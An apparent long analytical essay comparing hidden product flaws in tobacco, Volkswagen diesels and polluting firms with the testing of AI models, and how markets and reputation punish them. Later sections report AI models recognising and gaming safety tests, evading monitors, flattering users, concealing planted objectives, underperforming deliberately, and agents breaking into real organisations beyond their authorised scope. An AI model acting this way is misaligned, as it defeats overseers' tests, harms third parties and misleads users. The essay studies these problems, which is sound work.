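Addiction also kept customers from leaving. In a 1963 memo, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson described the company as "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988, and in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe it was.

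In a 2015 survey, 68% of American smokers wanted to quit and 55% had tried during the past year, but only about 7% had recently succeeded. This low success rate reduces *s*, the share of business that leaves after discovery. If all of a firm's customers want to leave but only 7% manage it each year, then at a discount rate of 10% the firm loses only a little over 40% of the value of their future business. Most smokers also started before they were 18, so the industry kept gaining customers who had not yet weighed the evidence.

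Chatbots have no ingredient like nicotine, though people can come to depend on a companion app, and some users like a chatbot's trait even though it harms them. More often, customers stay with a faulty product because switching is difficult. A company that has built its software around one developer's model may stay with that developer for years after learning about a fault.

### Light cigarettes and the smoking machine

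From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, measured tar with a machine. The machine drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. A pad caught the smoke particles, and tar was what remained after technicians subtracted water and nicotine. The procedure closely followed one that chemists at the American Tobacco Company had published in 1936. In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, and the industry's own laboratory took over most of the testing.

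Manufacturers lowered the reading by making rings of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. If half of every puff is air, the machine's 35 ml puff contains only 17.5 ml of smoke, and the machine reports about half the tar. A smoker who wants the usual dose of nicotine can take 70 ml puffs to get the full 35 ml of smoke, or cover the holes with lips or fingers. People did both, usually without knowing the holes were there. They could also puff more often or smoke more cigarettes.

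Djordjevic, Stellman and Zang (2000), in *Doses of Nicotine and Lung Carcinogens Delivered to Cigarette Smokers*, recorded how 133 people smoked and then programmed a machine to copy them. Smokers of low-yield brands took puffs of about 49 ml every 21 seconds and got 2.6 times as much tar as the official reading. Smokers of medium-yield brands got 1.9 times as much. The official test therefore understated the tar from both types of brand and exaggerated the difference between them.

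*Nicotine Yield From Machine-Smoked Cigarettes and Nicotine Intakes in Smokers* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2001) estimated nicotine intake from the saliva of 2,031 English smokers. When smoked by a machine, the lowest-yield cigarettes averaged 0.14 mg of nicotine and the highest-yield ones 0.91 mg, more than six times as much. But people who smoked the lowest-yield cigarettes took in an estimated 1.17 mg per cigarette, and those who smoked the highest-yield ones took in 1.31 mg, only 12% more. Tar and nicotine arrive in the same smoke, so smokers' exposure to tar probably also differed far less than the labels suggested.

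Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, followed more than 900,000 Americans for six years. Smokers of very low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filter cigarettes had similar risks of dying of lung cancer. Only smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had a clearly higher risk.

Buyers responded to the label as the theory of reputation predicts, by choosing cigarettes with lower measured tar, but the harm stayed almost the same. Cigarettes rated at 15 mg of tar or less had about 2% of the American market in 1967 and more than 80% in 1998. An advertisement for the brand True showed a smoker who, considering all she had heard, had decided either to quit or to smoke True. Some people who might have quit probably switched instead, though nobody knows how many.

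Philip Morris found in its own research in 1975 that people took larger puffs from Marlboro Lights than from regular Marlboros and got no less smoke. Judge Kessler ruled that the companies knew light cigarettes were no safer than regular ones but sold them as safer. Congress banned the word "light" in cigarette marketing starting in 2010, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

Competitors did expose one extreme case. In the early 1980s Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay cigarettes as containing 1 mg of tar. Grooves along the filter let in air that diluted the smoke. The testing machine left these grooves open, but smokers' lips squashed them. Rival manufacturers complained, and the FTC concluded that smokers got several times the advertised amount of tar. The rivals had the laboratories and the motive to find the trick, but much less reason to attack the ordinary vent holes in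 their own brands.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests by checking the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Laboratory tests are easy to distinguish from driving because the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Cleaning the exhaust all the time would have cost Volkswagen money, or made the cars less convenient and increased their fuel use.

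The cars had been on sale in the United States for about five years when researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesels on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the tests, expecting to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

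The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested the cars again and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted to installing software that cheated the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

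| Year | Volkswagen brand, US sales | Volkswagen group, worldwide deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 367,000 | 10.1 million |
| 2015 | 349,000 | 9.9 million |
| 2016 | 323,000 | 10.3 million |
| 2017 | 340,000 | 10.7 million |

Volkswagen's American sales fell by about 12% in two years, partly because it had stopped selling diesels there. Worldwide, the group's sales reached a record in the first full year after the scandal. By 2020 the scandal had cost the group more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, so most of the punishment came from regulators and courts.

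*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal also reduced American sales by other German makers, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $7.7 billion. Some buyers who avoided Volkswagen moved to these brands, but more buyers lost faith in German cars or in diesel. The estimate depends on a model of what people would otherwise have bought. If it is roughly right, a firm bears only part of the cost of its own deception. Its rivals then have a reason to want better tests, but if they all use the same trick, they also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

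### Developers test their own models

An AI developer usually decides which tests to run on a model, how much access outsiders get, and which results to publish in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing the company's flagship model before its release in September 2026 and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

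Developers also use their own models to grade the results. OpenAI had an earlier GPT model search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was gaming its overseers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns, in Anthropic's case, that evaluators from one family of models may agree because they share assumptions. Developers also judge whether their results cross their own safety thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi disputes one such decision by Anthropic, citing an estimate by the outside evaluator METR that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9.

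System cards include admissions that the tobacco companies would never have printed. Astra's card reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. But readers cannot tell which tests a developer ran and left out, and few people read a whole card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it behaves more as OpenAI intends. Evaluation awareness is mentioned only in the full card, where OpenAI expanded the section on the limits of these tests six days after the launch.

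Like the smoking machine, a test of an AI model can mislead even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. A developer might measure how often a chatbot invents facts when answering single short questions, while customers have conversations with it that last for hours. The published rate would be correct for the short questions but would give little information about how often the chatbot invents facts in those conversations.

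### How often models recognise tests

Reported rates of evaluation awareness vary widely because researchers count different things. The most common method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo did this for Astra, and OpenAI did it when it had Astra continue real programming tasks from the company's records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes another OpenAI study, which covered six models in a safety test and in comparable real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar count for six models with public weights.

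Anthropic uses a stricter definition that includes unspoken awareness. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scored whether recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice.

| Model and setting | What researchers counted | Rate |
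|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests | Remarks in the reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests | The same | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated programming work | The same | 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor |
| Six OpenAI models, Infobae | The same | 57.0% to 83.7% in the test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |
| Six public models, Heidari and colleagues | Any sign of awareness in the output | 0.2% to 6.1% |
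| Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 |

AI models already mentioned being tested at high rates in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model did so rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The rate has not risen steadily from one model to the next. In simulated research tasks that year, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 17.1% for a preview of the later Opus 4.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

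Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of conversations and asked which ones were tests. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means ranking every test above every real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure ability, and a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so counts of written remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

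### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In the OpenAI study, six models behaved worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of Volkswagen's cars. The study measured whether they respected warnings while programming, and their success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in comparable real use. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they identified the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in the task. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, but its result shows that a model can look worse than it is when it recognises a test.

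Other experiments found that some models behave better when told they are being tested or watched, as people fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task they could cheat on. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

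Researchers can also weaken a model's internal signal for being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behaviour increased moderately but remained less common than in an unmodified Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for the later Mythos Preview, reports that the same intervention made that model more willing to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception. Interfering with a model in this way can change other things too, so the experiments give only a rough idea of how it would behave if it believed a situation was real.

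Anthropic described the effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour as modest for Opus 4.8 and again for Sonnet 5, while calling the trend worth watching. Outside research is divided. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link awareness to inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness affected a choice but not whether the choices became better or worse.

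How much misbehaviour test awareness could hide depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If researchers measure a misbehaviour rate of *p* across all its tests, the real rate when it does not recognise a test is *p*/(1 − *a*). That is double the measured rate when *a* is one half, and a hundred times the measured rate when *a* is 99%.

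In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. If Astra had recognised half of those runs as tests and behaved well in them only for that reason, its real rate would still be just 0.34%. But that calculation counts only the awareness Astra put into words. If Astra nearly always recognised the tests without saying so, its real rate could be much higher. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

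The same uncertainty affects training meant to remove a bad trait. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might explain part of the improvement.

### Finding an equivalent of the road test

The West Virginia researchers could test a Volkswagen fairly by driving it, because the car's software could not distinguish their trip from a commuter's. Someone who buys ordinary access to a chatbot is less able to test it fairly, because a carefully constructed question may look like a test to the model no matter who sends it.

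OpenAI's nearest equivalent was the simulation with Astra, in which Astra and its predecessor both continued 54,218 programming tasks taken from OpenAI employees' records. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's runs and 0.135% of its predecessor's. Another model was given pairs of records, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

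This is better evidence than an artificial test, but OpenAI owned the records, built the simulation and supplied the judge. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this study without its permission, whereas Volkswagen's critics needed a car and some measuring equipment.

### A defeat device nobody programmed

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test, and investigators could look for the code and the people who had approved it. An AI model may develop a similar tendency without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues found that even models given only basic training on text distinguish internally between tests and ordinary conversations. Later training on examples of good answers strengthened this distinction. Training that rewards a model for satisfying a grader could also favour a model that detects when it is being graded.

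A developer that did not intend the tendency has less to hide than Volkswagen did, and it needs accurate tests itself. This may help explain why system cards discuss the problem openly. But the test results are no more reliable for a customer because the tendency was unintended, and there is no incriminating memo or line of code that might settle a dispute.

Light cigarettes are the closer comparison once a developer knows that its model behaves differently under test. Philip Morris learned that smokers were taking larger puffs, which it had not taught them to do, and kept marketing Marlboro Lights based on the smoking machine's reading.

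## Who is harmed, and whether buyers object

Customers can see clear evidence of a harm and still have no reason to leave. The harm may fall on other people, as when a factory pollutes a river that none of its customers use. Or customers may like the trait that harms them, as many people like a chatbot that flatters them.

In the honesty condition, both cases push *s*, the share of business that leaves after discovery, towards zero. At zero, the firm loses no business when the flaw is discovered and has no commercial reason to remove it afterwards, so finding it sooner or with more certainty makes no difference. If customers like the trait enough, *s* is negative, and discovery may attract business.

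### Harm to strangers

The economist Jonathan Karpoff argues that a bad reputation costs a firm money only when those who do business with it change their terms. Customers who feel cheated buy less or want a discount, lenders charge more interest, and good employees become harder to hire. People who live downstream of a polluting factory can sue or complain to a regulator, but they do no business with the factory, so they have no terms to change.

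Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested this with an event study, a method that measures what investors expect a piece of news to cost a firm. In a typical event study, researchers first estimate from earlier data how a firm's shares usually move with the market. The abnormal return is the part of a price change that this does not explain:

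abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*)

Here *R* is the return on the firm's shares over the days around the news, *M* is the return on the whole market, and *α* and *β* come from the earlier data.

A hypothetical firm is worth $10 billion, and its shares normally move one for one with the market. Over the two days around a report that it dumped waste, the market rises 0.5% and its shares fall 1.5%. The abnormal return is −2%, a loss of $200 million. If investors expect fines, damages and clean-up to cost $160 million, the other $40 million is the estimated reputational loss, which comes from lost sales and higher prices for labour and credit.

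That remainder measures lost trust only indirectly, because it also includes any error in the estimate of legal costs and the money the firm can no longer save by polluting. Share prices also move for unrelated reasons. If those movements typically amount to 2.8% over two days, a 2% fall at one firm shows very little, but an average over 478 firms would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

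Karpoff's team studied 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the team's paper by the asset manager Mirova. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported. In the 148 cases where the researchers also knew the fines, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, compared with an average share-price loss of 0.62%. Investors may have expected part of the penalty before the news, or thought the firm might escape it.

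When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about 20.5% of the share-price loss remained as a possible reputational penalty, but this was not statistically different from zero. A penalty that small is hard to detect in so few cases, so the true figure could be modest rather than zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damages were larger, but the type of harm made no difference. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that firms are disciplined mainly by the law, not by reputation.

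All the cases came from one newspaper, so the sample favours newsworthy ones, and it ends before social media. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the original analysis and extended it to more recent violations. In the newer data, share prices fell less than in the original data, and the average reputational penalty was still not significant. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the firms. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

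By contrast, Mirova reports that earlier work by the same researchers attributed more than 90% of the penalty for fraud to lost reputation, because the victims were people the firm traded with. Investors deceived by false accounts are in the same position. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American firms that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances, and put the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

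People who do business with a firm may still react when it harms a third party if they can infer from the harm how the firm will treat them. When a paint manufacturer pollutes a river with solvent, its customers learn little about whether the paint will last. But a company that gives an AI agent access to its servers has good reason to care if a similar agent has broken into someone else's. The argument from pollution may therefore underestimate how much harm by AI agents damages a firm's reputation.

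### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Most victims were not customers of the developer responsible, so these incidents are a rough natural test of Karpoff's argument.

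Early reports, which relied on unnamed sources, suggested that OpenAI's revenue soared afterwards. They put its run rate, which projects current sales over a full year, at over $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts the September figure at $50 billion on OpenAI's own measure. The higher figure was an attempt to put OpenAI's sales on Anthropic's basis. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of certain partner sales.

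Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* adds that investors reached the higher estimate by applying about 70% growth to their own August estimate of $40 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* says the August estimate was also on Anthropic's basis. Comparing August's $40 billion with September's $50 billion would therefore mix two measures.

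Revenue by quarter is a safer comparison, though the two companies' totals are not comparable. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the figures below, except those for the second quarter, which are worked out from the growth rates.

| Company | April to June | July to September | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion | Nearly 50% |
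| Anthropic | About $11.6 billion | About $17 billion | About 47% |

ChatGPT's paying customers also increased slightly, to about 100 million, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said growth in its business with companies had doubled by the end of September. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the previous quarter, a pace few companies could have kept up, but it still added more than $5 billion in quarterly revenue.

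OpenAI's sales then stalled. Its run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The article's sources mainly blame the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Customers had liked GPT-6, which OpenAI launched in September. The article does not mention the break-ins. If the sources are right, customers were responding to how well the models worked for them.

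None of this shows whether the break-ins cost OpenAI any business. Between July and September the company also launched a popular model, cut its prices sharply and promoted agents that automate customers' work. If the incidents had cost it 5% of that quarter's revenue, revenue would have grown by about 57% without them instead of nearly 50%, and no outsider could have detected the loss. Companies that signed contracts before July may also have had to wait months to leave.

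The reports on OpenAI's finances do not name any customer that left because of the break-ins. That is weak evidence that none did, because companies rarely announce why they let a contract lapse.

Investors could have punished OpenAI by asking for better terms. By December it had reduced both the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation, but investors were worried about its large losses and slowing sales. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations, had just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's breaches had attracted less attention than the attack on Hugging Face.

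An event study of the July incidents is impossible because neither developer's shares traded publicly at the time. Anthropic has since listed, so researchers could run one after its next incident. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

The developers imposed the clearest commercial consequences on themselves. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training and other work with its most capable models after further incidents. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that month.

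Shelving Astra does not show that the market protects strangers, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to the customer who gave it access, and OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits and regulators. The pauses also make the sales figures harder to interpret. If they left OpenAI with a weaker range of models in the autumn, part of the slowdown could be an indirect result of the incidents, even if no customer was angry about them.

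### Flattery that people prefer

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them when it should not. Users who notice it do not always object, although some did before OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes disagreement among ChatGPT users who noticed the flattery. Some said validation became meaningless if the chatbot would validate anything, while others valued it as a kind of therapy.

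The most detailed experiments on the subject come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Two of the experiments had already appeared in their 2025 preprint of the same title.

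In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
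|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smaller in real disputes, but still about one point on a seven-point scale of how right participants thought they were. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

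Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments with warm or neutral wording and with real disputes, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Many described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

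These ratings and stated intentions were collected after a single conversation, so they do not show how long people would keep using or paying for a chatbot. The study also compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral reply because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

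Both kinds of harm occur together here. The user enjoys the advice, while someone else, perhaps a sister or colleague, never gets an apology. That person may not know a chatbot was involved and has no subscription to cancel.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a similar preference in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, although agreement made them more extreme and more certain in their views. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. A developer that relies on users to report bias could therefore remove the wrong models.

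In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, none of them labelled, and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the flattering one, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

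The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether the appeal of a flattering AI wore off. Participants with a flattering AI felt increasingly understood by it. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts than those with a neutral AI, 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, a fifth of a standard deviation, and participants with the flattering AI spent no less time with other people.

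### Whether customers want still more flattery

These experiments suggest that competition will make chatbots increasingly flattering. Two other studies suggest the opposite, because they compared extra-flattering chatbots with an ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

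The ordinary chatbot was already biased, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet it moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. A biased adviser can still be useful if it mentions something the user had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

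Extra flattery cancelled most of this moderating effect. Users rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggests they were also less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery in newer ones.

An ordinary chatbot can do worse in other tasks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people had to discover the rule behind a set of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Of the participants who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used a default chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted whatever the user already suspected, but people needed counterexamples to solve the puzzle. In many of the decisions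 Conlon and Schwardmann studied, by contrast, people could benefit from any consideration they had missed.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a chatbot: a candid one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to flatter a little, one told to flatter a lot, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answers, the candid version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. In studies with 200 and 198 people, users found the candid version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

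The apparent disagreement among these studies largely disappears once their comparisons are side by side.

| What researchers compared with a flattering AI | Study | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Cheng and colleagues | The flattering AI |
| Chatbots that challenged users' views | *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | The flattering AI |
| Neutral and challenging chatbots | Ibrahim and colleagues | The flattering AI, by a small majority |
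| An ordinary chatbot | Naveed and Fain | No significant difference |
| An ordinary chatbot | Conlon and Schwardmann | The ordinary chatbot |

People seem to like chatbots to be about as agreeable as they are now. If so, the market will restrain a developer that makes its model much more agreeable, as it did with GPT-4o, but it will also discourage one that makes its model much more candid. The developer of the more candid model would be like the seller of the slower, more reliable model in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Customers would notice at once that the model gave them less approval, and few would credit it with better judgement.

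Users can exert this kind of pressure without cancelling a subscription, because developers train models to satisfy users, partly by using their ratings of individual answers. If people rate agreeable answers higher, training can make the next model more agreeable even while sales stay the same. This may help explain why ordinary chatbots already flatter as much as they do.

Developers might be able to reduce the harm without making their models less pleasant, by keeping them warm but having them give both sides. In the political experiments, the one-sided choice of facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did. Toning down the compliments alone would probably achieve little, because Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement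 affected people's judgement about as much in a neutral style as in a warm one.

Employers have more reason than individual users to pay for candour, because they bear the cost when their staff make bad decisions, but they would still have to see a difference in the work. In one of Naveed and Fain's studies, participants revised two e-mails with feedback from a chatbot, and the quality of the final e-mails did not differ significantly between the candid, ordinary and flattering versions of the chatbot.

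## Examining the model itself: how AI differs from fibres, pills and cigarettes

Investigators can examine an AI model much more closely than doctors could examine what asbestos, Vioxx or cigarettes did to the body. They can copy the model, rerun it on the same input, ask it millions of questions without injuring anyone, and partly read its internal workings. But hidden flaws in AI are harder to deal with in other ways, because the maker may not know that a flaw exists, every copy of the model shares it, and some of the harms people fear would happen all at once.

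### Rerunning a model with one detail changed

Merck had to compare two groups of patients because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. With an AI model, an investigator can run the same situation twice, changing one detail, to see what difference that detail makes. The model's output is partly random, so the investigator needs to run each version many times.

Anthropic used this method in its September 2026 assessment of what were by then four break-ins by its models. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran it from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before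 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not explain its behaviour well.

Another model, Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Both models had broken into real systems, but for different reasons, so the remedy for one might not work on the other.

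Anthropic learned less from the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. Researchers can match some patterns in these numbers to concepts. For Mythos 5, the analysis gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

Testing a model is also safer than testing a drug, but only if the test has no connection to the outside world. Vioxx gave some patients in the APPROVe trial heart attacks or strokes, whereas a simulated conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice hurts nobody. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

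### Searching for planted flaws

A search that finds no flaw in a model is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. Researchers can measure how well a search method works by planting a flaw in a model and having people look for it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means exploiting weaknesses in how a grader scores a task instead of doing the task as intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective.

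Marks and colleagues used methods that went beyond ordinary chat. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when replying. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, prompts and replies alone, which are all that most customers have access to, were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

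Human teams can search a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor instead. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models in two ways not to disclose it, which produced 56 models. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

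| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model more honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

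In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The auditor often ignored a useful tool or misread what it found. For example, records of one model showed it growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the auditor mistook this for sycophancy.

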